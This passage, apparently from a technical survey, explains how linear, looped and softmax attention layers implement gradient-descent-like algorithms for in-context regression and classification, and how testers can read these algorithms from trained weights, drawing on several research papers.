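the error that the current weights make on it. OV maps the example to $-\eta x_i$ in the weight slot. The layer multiplies the two, averages over the examples and adds the result to $w$, which gives exactly $w - \eta \nabla L(w)$. Earlier weight tokens have a score of zero, so they do not interfere. In the small prompt worked by hand, with $\eta = 1/4$, the model would write $(1.5, 0.5)$ and then $(0.75, 0.875)$. The layers in Lemma 1 never store $w$ and keep only the residuals, but here a tester can read each step directly from the output.

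Huang and colleagues prove that without intermediate tokens, the best possible layer takes one gradient descent step of size $n/(n+d+1)$, the same size as for predicting a label. For $d = 20$ and $n = 40$, its estimate of the task vector has an expected squared error of 6.9, compared with 20 for always answering zero. With intermediate tokens, a number of steps proportional to $\log d$ recovers the task vector almost exactly, provided that $n$ exceeds $d$ by a large enough logarithmic factor.

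Huang and colleagues also prove that gradient flow reaches approximately these weights. The theorem assumes that all irrelevant blocks start at zero, where they stay if the data is normally distributed. It also fixes the entry that multiplies the labels at $-1$, and requires the two remaining blocks to start as symmetric matrices with common eigenvectors and suitable signs. They report experiments in which training converges to the predicted weights, but the proof does not show whether the zeros would appear from an ordinary random start.

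The training data are another reason for caution. Huang and colleagues compute the intermediate weight vectors by running gradient descent on each prompt, then train the model to reproduce them one after another, with the true task vector as the last target. The result therefore shows that a layer can learn gradient descent from demonstrations. In the earlier experiments the model was trained only on the final answer, so a gradient step in its weights was stronger evidence that training favours this algorithm.

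The trained layer generalises beyond its demonstrations. It can take more steps than it did in training, and Huang and colleagues prove that its small errors do not build up. It also works for new input covariances, as long as all eigenvalues lie safely between 0 and $2/\eta$, the range in which gradient descent converges. With $\eta = 0.5$, that includes inputs with variances up to nearly 4. A single stored step would overshoot on such inputs, but with a chain of thought the layer recomputes the prediction errors at every step, so each step can partly correct the one before. However, because the training inputs were isotropic, the learned preconditioner is approximately a multiple of the identity, so directions with little variance will need many more steps.

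## Reading the weights of layers that are applied repeatedly

Instead of stacking layers with separate weights, a model can apply one layer several times. Researchers call this weight tying, and they call the resulting models looped or recurrent. However many passes the model makes, it has a single KQ and a single OV. If the inputs stay fixed between passes, every pass takes a gradient step with the same preconditioner $A$, and with noiseless labels the error after $L$ passes is

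$$w^* - w_L = (I - A S)^L\, w^* .$$

Such a model should be easier to read than a stack. A tester has only one matrix to extract and doesn't have to sort step sizes before comparing them with a prediction. The model also has less room to shift scale factors between layers, because all passes share the same weights.

The disadvantage is that the model cannot make one step long and the next short. In the earlier two-layer example, taking two steps of 0.74 instead of the best steps of 1.25 and 0.52 raises the loss from 0.36 to 0.50.

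### Recurrent models that match GD++

In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer that they applied twice to each prompt. It did better than two tuned steps of plain gradient descent. By the end of training, it matched GD++, the variant that also transforms the inputs at every pass, both on ordinary prompts and on input distributions absent from its training. A layer applied ten times gave similar results.

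In both cases, they could average the trained weights with those of GD++ without increasing the loss. This averaging had failed for most seeds with separate layers. The match in outputs is also more convincing here, because GD++ has only two numbers to tune, a step size and $\gamma$, compared with ten for the five-layer model.

Both numbers can be read from the weights. Von Oswald and colleagues plotted the products of a layer trained with three passes. After rescaling, KQ looked like the construction. The diagonal of OV held one repeated value, which gives $\gamma$, and then the step size in the corner. In layers trained with two passes, they found $\gamma$ to be 0.179, 0.099, 0.056 and 0.029 for prompts with 10, 25, 50 and 100 examples. Most of this decline comes from the normaliser, because their layer sums over the examples. Multiplied by the number of examples $n$, the values are 1.8,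 2.5, 2.8 and 2.9.

The changes to the inputs partly make up for the fixed step size. If the layer averages over the examples, then on long prompts with isotropic inputs of variance 1, these changes scale the second step by $(1-\gamma)^2$, as they do with separate layers. With $\gamma = 0.35$, the second step is effectively 42% as long as the first, which is about the ratio of 0.52 to 1.25. Even so, the tied layer applied ten times performed worse than the stack of five separate layers. Von Oswald and colleagues attribute this to each layer in the stack having its own step size and $\gamma$.

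### What training a looped layer converges to

Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, proved where the global minimum of a looped linear layer lies. They set all weights to zero except $A$, the corner of OV, which they fixed at 1, and the vector $v$ in the last row of OV. The inputs had covariance $\Sigma$ and the task vectors had covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$. At every global minimum, $v$ is zero and

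$$(1 - c)\,\Sigma^{-1} \preceq A \preceq (1 + c)\,\Sigma^{-1}, \qquad c = 8\left(\frac{8Ld^2}{\sqrt n}\right)^{1/(2L)} .$$

$A$ differs from $\Sigma^{-1}$ by at most a fraction $c$ in any direction. For separate layers, Ahn and colleagues had shown only that the gradient is close to zero at some multiples of $\Sigma^{-1}$.

The bound is useful only for extremely long prompts. For two passes in two dimensions, the theorem requires about a million examples per prompt, and $c$ falls below 1 only once there are about 70 billion.

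A further theorem covers training by gradient flow with isotropic inputs and $v = 0$. As long as the loss is above a floor proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, the squared length of its gradient is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{16}\,(\text{loss})^{(2L-1)/L},$$

so training cannot stall while the loss is high. The guaranteed speed drops as the number of passes grows. Reducing the loss a hundredfold takes about 10 times as long with two passes, and nearly 100 times as long with many.

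Huang and colleagues object that the final loss guaranteed by this analysis is worse than a single layer's loss, which is of order $d^2/n$, so the theorems do not prove that looping helps. But looping does help, since for $d = 2$ and $n = 100$ the exact loss is 0.058 for the best single step and 0.0042 for the best two equal steps.

In experiments with isotropic inputs, Gatmiry and colleagues found that $A$ approached the identity even on prompts with fewer examples than dimensions, far outside the range of the proofs. On such short prompts, $A$ can only approach the identity up to a scale factor. With five examples in five dimensions, the best step size for two passes is 0.42, not 1. They also report that $A$ failed to converge with a single pass. With one pass, the loss is a convex quadratic function of $A$, which rules out its shape as the cause, so the training settings are a more likely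 explanation.

Layers trained with two or five passes kept improving when Gatmiry and colleagues applied them for more passes at test time, including on prompts with a different input covariance. The single layer of von Oswald and colleagues diverged when applied repeatedly unless they damped its updates. Training with several passes probably explains the difference. If a step overshoots so far that the error grows, each further pass multiplies the growth, so training with several passes strongly favours steps that can be repeated without increasing the error.

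### A preconditioner that rotates the gradient

In their proof, Gatmiry and colleagues write the loss in terms of the square root of $A$, tacitly assuming that $A$ is symmetric. The best $A$ may not be symmetric on prompts of ordinary length. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, proves this for a layer applied twice in two dimensions.

Ott starts by reducing the attention layer to preconditioned gradient descent, as Ahn and colleagues did, but without assuming symmetry. The preconditioner then turns out to be the transpose of the matrix in KQ, a detail that the original lemma omits. From here on, $A$ stands for the preconditioner itself. For isotropic inputs and task vectors, averaging over the task vector and the query turns the in-context loss into

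$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert (I - A S)^L \bigr\rVert_F^2 .$$

Training a tied layer is therefore equivalent to choosing the single matrix that makes $L$ gradient steps most accurate on average. Anisotropic inputs with covariance $\Sigma$ reduce to the isotropic case after whitening if the task vectors have covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$.

Any matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and a skew-symmetric part, whose transpose is its negative. For $L = d = 2$, Ott shows that the symmetric part is a multiple of the identity at every critical point, which leaves two unknowns:

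$$A = \begin{pmatrix} a & k \\ -k & a \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix scales the gradient and turns it by a fixed angle. With fewer than 15 examples per prompt, the loss has one critical point, the global minimum at $k = 0$. With 15 or more examples, that point is a saddle and the loss has two global minima, where the matrix turns the gradient by the same angle in opposite directions.

A short calculation shows why turning the gradient can help. Take the eigenvectors of $S$ as coordinates, with eigenvalues $s_1$ and $s_2$, and let $e_i = 1 - a s_i$ be the fraction of the error that one plain step leaves in direction $i$. Two equal steps leave $e_i^2$, which is never negative. Two steps of different sizes, $a + \delta$ and $a - \delta$, leave

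$$e_i^2 - \delta^2 s_i^2 ,$$

which is closer to zero on average for a suitable $\delta$. A tied layer cannot vary its steps, but it can get a similar subtraction from $k$, because a quarter turn applied twice reverses a vector. Its two steps leave

$$(I - AS)^2 = \begin{pmatrix} e_1^2 - k^2 s_1 s_2 & -k s_2 (e_1 + e_2) \\ k s_1 (e_1 + e_2) & e_2^2 - k^2 s_1 s_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal entries are the price, since they mix errors from one direction into the other. They are small when $e_1$ and $e_2$ have opposite signs, which happens when a plain step is too long in one direction and too short in the other. On average, $e_1 e_2$ equals

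$$(1 - a)^2 - \frac{a^2}{n} .$$

On short prompts, the best step size $a$ is well below 1, the first term dominates, and rotation increases the loss. On long prompts, $a$ is close to 1 and the second term dominates. This rough criterion changes sign between 17 and 18 examples, close to the exact threshold of 15.

The table evaluates Ott's formulas for $d = L = 2$ and adds the loss of two separate layers with different step sizes.

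| Examples | $a$ | $k$ | Loss, tied, no rotation | Loss, tied, with rotation | Loss, two step sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.784 | 0.017 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.085 |
| 20 | 0.833 | 0.102 | 0.0760 | 0.0758 | 0.0525 |
| 30 | 0.884 | 0.120 | 0.0384 | 0.0380 | 0.0256 |
| 100 | 0.963 | 0.090 | 0.0042 | 0.0041 | 0.0026 |

Rotating the gradient helps much less than varying the step size. In these cases, the rotation is at most about 8 degrees and lowers the loss by 3% or less, whereas using two different step sizes lowers it by about 30% to 40%. On very long prompts, $k$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, so $A$ still approaches $\Sigma^{-1}$, in agreement with Gatmiry and colleagues.

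### How the threshold depends on size and depth

For larger models, Ott minimised the loss numerically and recorded the shortest prompt length at which the norm of the skew part exceeded 0.01. In six dimensions, this length fell from 39 examples with two passes to 15 with four. A formula fitted to all the thresholds is

$$n_{\text{crit}} = 6.95 + 0.45\,d + 12.67\,\frac{d^{1.44}}{L^{2.43}} .$$

The formula gives about 14.2 for $d = L = 2$, while the proof gives 15. Its average error is about one example, but it can be off by more than five, mostly when there are few passes. Extrapolating from it is also risky, because with ten passes the measured thresholds are exactly $d + 4$, which rises about twice as fast with $d$ as the formula's linear term.

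The skew part can appear much more abruptly than it does in two dimensions. With $d = 5$ and six passes, its norm jumped from almost zero to about 0.4 at ten examples. Thresholds like this are probably uncertain by an example or so. Ott varied the prompt length, the number of passes and the dimension in turn. All three series include the setting $d = 5$, $L = 6$, $n = 10$, but a skew part appeared there in only two of them.

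Ott also reports that the singular values of the skew part become nearly equal soon after the onset, which would mean the rotation acts equally strongly in every direction. This cannot be exactly right in five dimensions, because a skew-symmetric matrix of odd size always has a singular value of zero.

These results are consistent with the two-layer theorem of Ahn and colleagues, which concerns separate layers. The theorem assumes symmetric matrices, which excludes rotation, so it cannot show whether rotation would help. For long prompts in two dimensions, the calculation above extends to separate layers and suggests that rotation would not help, because a small rotation in either layer or both increases the loss at the best pair of step sizes. For tied layers, however, assuming symmetry would give the wrong optimum for prompts with 15 or more examples.

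### Checking a trained block for rotation

To look for rotation, a tester can split the extracted matrix, after whitening if the inputs are anisotropic, into

$$\tfrac12\left(A + A^\top\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12\left(A - A^\top\right)$$

and report the Frobenius norm of each part. The squares of the two norms add up to the squared norm of $A$, so nothing gets lost. The normalised distance to the identity does not separate the two parts. For the optimum with 30 examples in the table, that distance is 0.13, which looks like slightly unfinished training, although the entire difference is skew and the layer is at its global minimum.

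Noise in the weights also produces a skew part. If the errors in the entries are independent and equally large, the skew part and the off-diagonal entries of the symmetric part have the same norm on average. A skew part several times larger than those symmetric entries is much better evidence of rotation than a nonzero skew norm alone. Different seeds can rotate the gradient in opposite directions, so the tester should compute the norms for each run before averaging them.

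The initial weights can also hide the effect. When the inputs are isotropic and the matrix is symmetric, rotating the gradient in either direction changes the loss by the same amount, so the gradient of the loss has no skew-symmetric part. A matrix initialized at zero or the identity therefore stays symmetric under gradient flow and can end at the saddle, unless sampling noise pushes it away. Using the same matrix for keys and queries rules out rotation, because the key-query product is then always symmetric.

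Rotation may depend on the imposed zeros, since Ott found in preliminary checks that the skew part did not persist without them. This would fit the explanation above, because a layer that can change its inputs between passes can already vary its effective step size. Ott also compared two older language models, BERT and ALBERT, and found no significant difference in the skew parts of their key-query products, although only ALBERT shares weights across layers. Neither model learned from regression prompts, so this comparison is only a weak test of the theory.

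## Reading the weights of softmax attention

Practical transformers keep the softmax that linear attention leaves out. It turns the scores $s_i = x_i^\top U x_q$ into attention weights

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

which are all positive and sum to one. If $u$ and $v$ are zero, a head predicts $c\sum_i p_i y_i$, a weighted average of the example labels multiplied by the OV entry $c$. This makes the head a kernel smoother, a method also called kernel regression.

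With softmax, doubling $U$ and halving $c$ now changes the output, so a tester can read the sizes of KQ and OV separately after including any factor the code applies to the scores.

### Two heads that cancel the average label

When the scores are small, $e^{s}$ is close to $1 + s$. Write $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the averages of the example inputs and labels. The attention weights are then about $\frac1n(1 + s_i - \bar s)$, and the head predicts

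$$c\,\bar y \;+\; \frac{c}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,(x_i - \bar x)^\top U x_q .$$

The second term is nearly a preconditioned gradient step. The first term does not depend on the query and only adds error, because the average label of a prompt is random. A second head with $-U$ and $-c$ contributes $-c\,\bar y$ and another copy of the gradient term, so the average label cancels and the step doubles. Von Oswald and colleagues proposed this correction in 2023, though they treated the softmax denominator as a constant factor. Keeping track of the denominator produces the $\bar x$.

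In the prompt worked through earlier, the inputs were $(3, 1)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-3, 1)$, the labels were 5, 2 and $-1$, and the query was $(1, 1)$. With $U = 0.1\,I$, the scores are 0.4, 0.1 and $-0.2$, and the weighted average of the labels is 2.59. With $U = -0.1\,I$, the weighted average is 1.41. These values lie on either side of the unweighted average, 2, and differ by 1.18, close to the 1.2 that the expansion gives.

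The result is one step of debiased gradient descent, which predicts

$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,(x_i - \bar x)^\top x_q .$$

"Debiased" means only that the method subtracts the average input before taking the step. With $\eta = 1/4$, the debiased method predicts 1.5 on this prompt, while plain gradient descent predicts 2. The second input coordinate is 1 in every example, so subtracting the average makes it 0 in all of them.

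For normally distributed inputs with mean zero, the centred sum over $n$ examples has the same distribution as the uncentred sum over $n - 1$. A debiased step is therefore exactly as accurate as a plain step with one example fewer. The best matrix also changes slightly, from the linear-attention optimum to

$$U = \left(\Sigma + \frac{\tau\,\Omega^{-1}}{n}\right)^{-1},$$

where $\Omega$ is again the covariance of the task vectors and $\tau$ the total variance of a label. In a softmax layer with small scores, the quantity to compare with this target is $\sum_h c_h U_h$, provided that the entries $c_h$ sum to zero.

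One can test this description without access to the weights by changing the prompt in two ways. The first is to add the same vector to every example input and leave the labels unchanged. This shifts all scores equally, so a softmax layer's prediction stays exactly the same, while a linear layer's generally changes. The second is to add a constant $k$ to every label, which moves the prediction by $k\sum_h c_h$. This shift is zero only if the OV entries sum to zero.

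### What training finds with one, two and four heads

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained one-layer softmax models on prompts with 40 examples in five dimensions. The inputs were standard normal, the task vectors had covariance $I/d$, and the label noise had variance 0.1. They trained the key, query, value and output matrices separately and did not constrain any entries to be zero. Training started from PyTorch's default random initialisation and ran for 500,000 steps of Adam, with 256 new prompts per step.

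In every head, $u$ and $v$ were close to zero and $U$ was close to a multiple of the identity, $\omega I$. This leaves two numbers per head, $\omega$ and $c$, which always had the same sign.

| | One head | Two heads |
|---|---|---|
| KQ multiple $\omega$ | 0.52 | 0.127 and −0.127 |
| OV entry $c$ | 1.42 | 3.50 and −3.50 |
| Sum of the OV entries | 1.42 | 0 |
| Sum of the products $c\,\omega$ | 0.74 | 0.887 |
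| Typical spread of the scores | 1.2 | 0.28 |

The formula for the debiased step predicts a multiple of 0.879, so the trained pair is within 1% of that value. The best multiple for a plain step would be 0.860.

In the four-head model, one head was positive, two were negative, and one was idle, with both KQ and OV near zero. The three active heads had KQ multiples of about 0.13 in absolute value. The positive head's OV entry was about 3.5 and those of the two negative heads added up to about −3.5, so the model computed the same function as the two-head model. The error curves of the multi-head models also coincided.

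The single head, unlike the pair, can't cancel the average label $\bar y$, whose variance is 1.1/40, or 0.0275. With scores as small as the pair's, it would need $c = 7$ for the same step size, and the term $c\,\bar y$ alone would add 1.35 to the loss, more than the total loss of 1.1 for a model that always predicts zero. Larger scores allow a smaller $c$ but concentrate the attention on fewer examples. At the trained values, an example whose score is one standard deviation above average gets about three times the weight of an average one, compared with 1.3 times in the positive head of the pair. The single head is therefore a true kernel regressor that averages the labels of similar inputs, and its error is higher than the pair's at all the prompt lengths tested.

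He and colleagues also plot the errors of debiased and plain gradient descent, and both are indistinguishable from the two-head model's error, as the calculation above implies. With 40 examples, the best debiased step has an error of 0.143 above the noise, and the best plain step 0.140, so the evidence for centring comes from the softmax formula rather than the error curves.

They describe the multi-head model as optimal up to a proportional factor. For long prompts in many dimensions, they prove an upper bound on the ratio of its error to that of optimally tuned ridge regression. At the noise level and ratio of dimensions to examples in their experiment, the bound is about 2.1. This bound grows without limit as the noise disappears, which is expected because least squares then has no error.

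Softmax attention did better than linear attention in another of their comparisons. They trained both on prompts with 40 examples and tested them on prompts with up to 100, and the softmax models kept improving while the linear one got worse. But their linear layer keeps the factor 1/40 on longer prompts, so with 100 examples its step is 2.5 times too long. A linear layer that divides by the actual number of examples doesn't have this problem.

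### Why the heads have these values

He and colleagues derive an approximate loss for layers of this form. With $\omega_h$ and $c_h$ for the two numbers of head $h$, it is

$$1 + \sigma^2 - 2\sum_h c_h\omega_h + \Big(\sum_h c_h\omega_h\Big)^2 + \frac{1+\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{g,h} c_g c_h\, e^{d\,\omega_g\omega_h} .$$

The last term is the error from having finitely many examples, and expanding its exponential explains most of the trained pattern. The first part of the expansion is proportional to $\left(\sum_h c_h\right)^2$ and pushes the sum of the OV entries towards zero. The second part shrinks the step and, together with the earlier terms, sets $\sum_h c_h\omega_h$ to 0.879. The remaining parts are smallest when the scores of all active heads are equal in size and very small.

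The optimum is therefore a limit that training cannot reach, where KQ is zero and OV is infinitely large. According to the formula, reducing KQ from its trained value of 0.127 to zero would lower the loss by only about 0.0001. He et al. accordingly find that the final size of KQ depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps. A tester should treat the sum of the products as a prediction, but not the value 0.127.

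For a single head, the formula has an ordinary minimum at $\omega = 1/\sqrt d = 0.45$ and $c = 1.63$, a result that He and colleagues credit to a 2024 analysis by Siyu Chen and colleagues. The trained values, 0.52 and 1.42, each differ from these by more than 10%, although their product is close to the predicted one. The difference is probably because the formula is least accurate for large scores.

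### Consistency across random starts

He and colleagues report that each head's two-number form, the matching signs and the zero sum appear early in training and persist. They also report that runs from different random weights follow similar trajectories. In these runs, KQ first grows and then shrinks, while OV grows steadily. Someone reading the weights early would therefore find scores that are too large and infer kernel regression with a narrow kernel, although the sum of products may already be close to its final value.

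The number of idle heads differs between runs. A two-head model has none, because it needs one head of each sign. He and colleagues saw idle heads in both three-head and four-head models, depending on the seed. In the four-head run, the idle head's KQ matrix looked disordered at first and then shrank to zero.

He and colleagues don't state how many seeds they used or report the spread of the final values, so their evidence is weaker than a count of successes would be. A 2024 study by Cui and colleagues offers partial support. He and colleagues note that it had already found diagonal KQ matrices of opposite sign in two-head softmax models and no gain from additional heads.

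Earlier experiments by von Oswald and colleagues agree less closely. On their usual ten-example prompts, one softmax head failed to match a gradient step however they tuned the learning rate and initial weights. Adding a second head closed most of the gap, but the match was still less exact than for linear attention. Centring may account for some of the remaining gap, because it amounts to losing one of the ten examples, which raises the loss of the best step by about 5%.

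The two heads' KQ matrices both had off-diagonal entries, so neither was a clean multiple of the identity. After each matrix was multiplied by its head's OV entry, the off-diagonal values in the two heads were nearly opposite, and only the sum was diagonal. Anyone who inspected just one head would have concluded that the prediction had failed. The sum should therefore be checked first. A tidy pattern within each head is an additional finding that may depend on how long training runs.

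### Inputs with unequal variances

To test for preconditioning, He and colleagues trained a two-head model on correlated inputs, in which coordinates $i$ and $j$ had covariance $0.5^{|i-j|}$. The OV entries stayed roughly the same. The KQ blocks became $\gamma M$ and $-\gamma M$, where $\gamma$ is small and $M$ is no longer a multiple of the identity. A layer with these weights takes a debiased gradient step with $M$ as the preconditioner.

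They compared $M$ with $\Sigma^{-1}$ and with the optimal matrix for linear attention. For these inputs, $\Sigma^{-1}$ is exactly zero more than one place away from the diagonal, while the optimal matrix has small nonzero entries there. The trained $M$ also had such entries, so they conclude that it is closer to the optimal matrix for linear attention, though they cannot prove that the two are equal.

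The comparison relies on very faint entries in heat maps. The table lists the entries of $\Sigma^{-1}$ and of the target for a debiased step, which differs from the linear-attention optimum by only about 2%.

| Entry | $\Sigma^{-1}$ | Debiased target, $n = 40$ |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, middle coordinates | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| Diagonal, first and last coordinate | 1.33 | 1.09 |
| One place off the diagonal | −0.67 | −0.45 |
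| Two places off | 0 | −0.03 |

The diagonal would distinguish the two candidates for the sum $\sum_h c_h U_h$ much better, because they differ there by more than 20%. Shorter training prompts would increase the difference. The experiment shows convincingly that softmax attention adapts KQ to the input covariance, but it gives weaker evidence about the finite-prompt correction.

Papers on training speed use "preconditioning" for what an outer optimiser such as Muon does to the training gradient. Fast convergence with such an optimiser is not evidence that the trained layer preconditions its own step on the examples.

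### Heads shared between tasks

Adding up the heads matters even more when a model predicts several labels at once. He et al. trained models on prompts with six input coordinates and two labels, where the first label depended on coordinates 1 to 4 and the second on coordinates 3 to 6.

With four heads, the model used a separate pair of heads for each label, and the KQ entries for the two coordinates irrelevant to that label were zero. With two heads, both labels shared one pair, which used all six coordinates and gave slightly more weight to the two relevant to both labels (0.13 compared with 0.12).

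With three heads, the model still computed a separate gradient step for each label, but no head served only one label. One head was negative for the first label and positive for the second. For each label, the product of the OV entry and KQ, summed over the heads, was about 1 on the four relevant coordinates and 0 on the other two. The arrangement of the heads varied between runs.

Counting free parameters suggests why three heads are enough. The OV entries for each label must sum to zero, so with two heads both labels must use multiples of the same matrix. A third head lets the matrices differ.

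### Other activation functions and ReLU

He et al. also replaced the exponential in the softmax with other functions $f$, still dividing by the sum over the examples. They tried $1 + Cx$, $(1 + Cx)^2$ and $1 + \tanh x$, all of which are approximately 1 plus a multiple of $x$ near zero. Each two-head model again had one positive and one negative head. The step size implied by the weights was 0.88 for $1 + Cx$, 1.00 for $1 + \tanh x$ and 1.01 for $(1 + Cx)^2$.

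The last two appear to miss the target by about 15% because the step size comes from a first-order expansion. The actual steps are shorter than this estimate, since the squares make the denominator larger than $n$ and the hyperbolic tangent flattens for large scores. Correcting for this lowers both values to between 0.88 and 0.89. The exponential needs no such correction on long prompts with normally distributed inputs, where the softmax-weighted average of the labels is exactly linear in the query.

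ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and keeps positive ones, does not fit this pattern, because it has no constant term near zero. Without normalisation, two heads are enough to recover linear attention exactly:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-s) = s .$$

This holds for scores of any size and involves no centring. A single ReLU head can also take the right step on average if the inputs are symmetric around zero, but it drops the half of the examples with negative scores, which roughly doubles the sampling error. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) classes the theorem for ReLU attention in Ahn and colleagues' 2023 paper as a weight construction, so the theorem shows what such a layer can express, not what training finds.

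### Classification as a kernel gradient step

Dragutinović and colleagues mainly study classification with a single attention head. For each prompt, they draw $C$ class vectors at random on the unit sphere and label each input, also on the sphere, with the class of the nearest vector. Each class has the same number of examples. The model outputs one number per class, and a final softmax turns these into probabilities.

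For linear attention, little changes from regression. At zero weights, a linear classifier gives every class the probability $1/C$. One gradient step on the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification, then gives class $k$ the output

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i \text{ in class } k} x_i^\top x_q ,$$

plus a term that is the same for all classes and that the final softmax ignores. A linear layer can compute this exactly, and the trained layer matched it closely.

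With softmax attention, the output for class $k$ is a constant $c_\eta$ times the share of attention on that class's examples. Dragutinović and colleagues interpret this as gradient descent in the feature space of a Gaussian kernel, which measures similarity by distance. On the unit sphere, $e^{x_i^\top x_q/\sigma^2}$ is such a kernel up to a constant factor, where $\sigma$ is now the kernel's width. One gradient step from zero adds up the kernel values for each class. The softmax also divides each sum by the total over all examples. Dragutinović and colleagues treat this division as a learning rate that adapts to the prompt and becomes smaller when many examples lie near the query.

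He and colleagues call this same formula kernel regression when a single head produces it. The gradient descent interpretation fits imperfectly here because the learning rate depends on the query as well as on the examples, whereas an ordinary gradient step updates the classifier once and then applies it to every query. As with a single linear layer, examining the weights cannot settle whether to call the computation kernel regression or gradient descent.

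A single head is enough in this task because the classes are equally common in every prompt. The constant term, which is the average label, is therefore the same for every class and drops out. With unbalanced classes, it would favour the most common one.

The two constants can be read from the trained weights. The mean diagonal entry of the KQ input block gives $c_\sigma$, which sets the width through $\sigma^2 = \sqrt{d+C}/c_\sigma$. In the OV label block, adding a constant to a whole column changes all outputs equally, so it has no effect on the probabilities. Subtracting each column's mean off-diagonal entry from the whole column removes this constant and leaves a nearly diagonal block, whose mean diagonal entry is $c_\eta$.

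For three dimensions, five classes and 100 examples, this gave $c_\sigma = 31.07$ and $c_\eta = 7.15$, which makes the kernel width about 0.3, or 17 degrees on the sphere. The formula with these constants reproduced the model's predictions, while $c_\sigma = 25$ and $c_\eta = 5$ gave a visibly worse match. This is a stricter test than fitting the constants to the outputs, because the weights fix them in advance.

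Comparisons with restricted models suggest that most of the softmax layer's accuracy comes from learning a suitable width. Kernel gradient descent with a tuned width but a fixed learning rate was almost as accurate as the softmax layer, but had a higher loss because its confidence was less well adjusted. A softmax layer with the width fixed at 1 did much worse.

Two findings limit the result. In ten dimensions, the extracted $c_\eta$ was still growing when training ended, although the loss looked flat, and a direct search found that its best value was near 8,000. Different seeds could also lead to different algorithms. Most runs copied the labels of nearby examples, but some attended to the most distant examples and subtracted their labels. Dragutinović and colleagues call this elimination and found, using 20 seeds per setting, that it was more common with few classes.

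Elimination corresponds to a negative head. In regression with symmetric inputs, a single positive head and its negative mirror image have exactly the same loss, because reversing an input also reverses its label. In this classification task, reversing an input doesn't give it an opposite class, so the two solutions are not equivalent, and a report should state which one a run found.

### A softmax layer trained by a gradient descent teacher

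In one kind of classification, softmax attention computes a gradient step exactly, with no need for small scores or a second head. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, use labels of $+1$ and $-1$ and give the model the products $z_i = y_i x_i$. As in the chain-of-thought study by Huang and colleagues, the model outputs a weight vector $\theta$, here for a linear classifier. The loss on the examples is $L(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_i e^{-\theta^\top z_i}$. Dividing its gradient by the loss gives

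$$\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)} = -\,\frac{\sum_i e^{-\theta^\top z_i}\, z_i}{\sum_j e^{-\theta^\top z_j}} .$$

The right-hand side is a softmax average of the $z_i$ with a minus sign. A head whose scores are $-\theta^\top z_i$ therefore takes one step of normalised gradient descent, and the softmax denominator supplies the division. (Elsewhere "normalised" often means dividing by the length of the gradient, which is a different method.)

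Zhang and Cao then trained a single layer to imitate a teacher that takes one ordinary gradient step of size $\alpha$ from a random starting vector of length 1. They prove that training converges to the normalised step instead. The relevant block of the value matrix approaches a multiple of the identity close to $\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each input coordinate, and the KQ block approaches a multiple close to $-1$. In experiments with 20 to 30 dimensions, heat maps showed almost nothing outside these two blocks, and the multiples ended near the predicted values.

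They suggest that transformers may discover algorithms that differ from the one they are trained to copy. A simpler explanation is that a layer of this form always divides by the loss, so it cannot copy the teacher exactly. But when $n$ and $d$ are large, the loss at the teacher's random starting points is close to $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ on most prompts. Multiplying the normalised step by this typical value makes it almost equal to the ordinary step, which is why the training loss still came close to zero.

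The two methods are hard to distinguish from the first step alone, but they diverge when the layer runs repeatedly. For $\sigma = 1$, the layer always multiplies the normalised gradient by about $1.65\,\alpha$, whereas the teacher would multiply it by only $0.1\,\alpha$ once the loss on the examples has fallen to 0.1. In tests with new input distributions, the looped layer stayed close to normalised gradient descent and found the true direction faster than ordinary gradient descent.

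The convergence proof starts with all weights at zero. Symmetry then keeps every other block at zero, so the proof does not show that the pattern would emerge from random weights. Zhang and Cao also trained looped models of up to 20 passes directly on the true direction, without a gradient descent teacher. The 20-pass model's weights had the same block pattern. This is better evidence that training tends to produce this algorithm, although their theory does not cover that case.

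## Comparing with other algorithms in full transformers and language models

In the layers examined so far, each token holds the input and label values themselves, so every block of KQ and OV has a known meaning. The blocks in full transformers don't have such known meanings, and researchers have mostly compared behaviour instead of interpreting weight matrices.

### What replaces the matrices

The 12-layer GPT-2 model of Garg and colleagues first uses a learned embedding to map each 20-dimensional input to a vector with 256 entries. None of these entries stands for a particular input coordinate or for the label. Another training run could spread the same information across them differently, so a KQ matrix that computes a perfect preconditioned step could look like noise.

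In the first layer, a tester could largely undo the embedding by multiplying KQ by the embedding matrix on both sides. This no longer works in later layers, because the MLPs (small feed-forward networks between the attention layers) have changed the tokens nonlinearly. Layer normalisation also makes the effective matrix depend on the prompt. The model has 96 heads, and an early head's output passes through all the later layers before reaching the prediction.

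Researchers plot the model's error against the number of examples and compare the curve with those of known algorithms. They also fit a new linear output map, or readout, to each layer's hidden states to find out what can already be predicted from that layer. Finally, they train a small model, called a probe, to recover a quantity such as the fitted weight vector from the hidden states.

This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from a single linear layer, where the theory predicts $d^2$ numbers before training and the extracted matrix has to match them. For a full transformer, researchers can only compare the model with algorithms they have thought of, and they usually choose the number of steps that fits best. A new readout also adds some computation, and a probe can find information that the model never uses.

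### Newton's method in a GPT-style model

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained the same architecture on the same task, with up to 40 noiseless examples in 20 dimensions. They then froze the model and fitted a readout to each layer. The predictions improved from layer to layer, as they would if each layer refined the previous layer's estimate.

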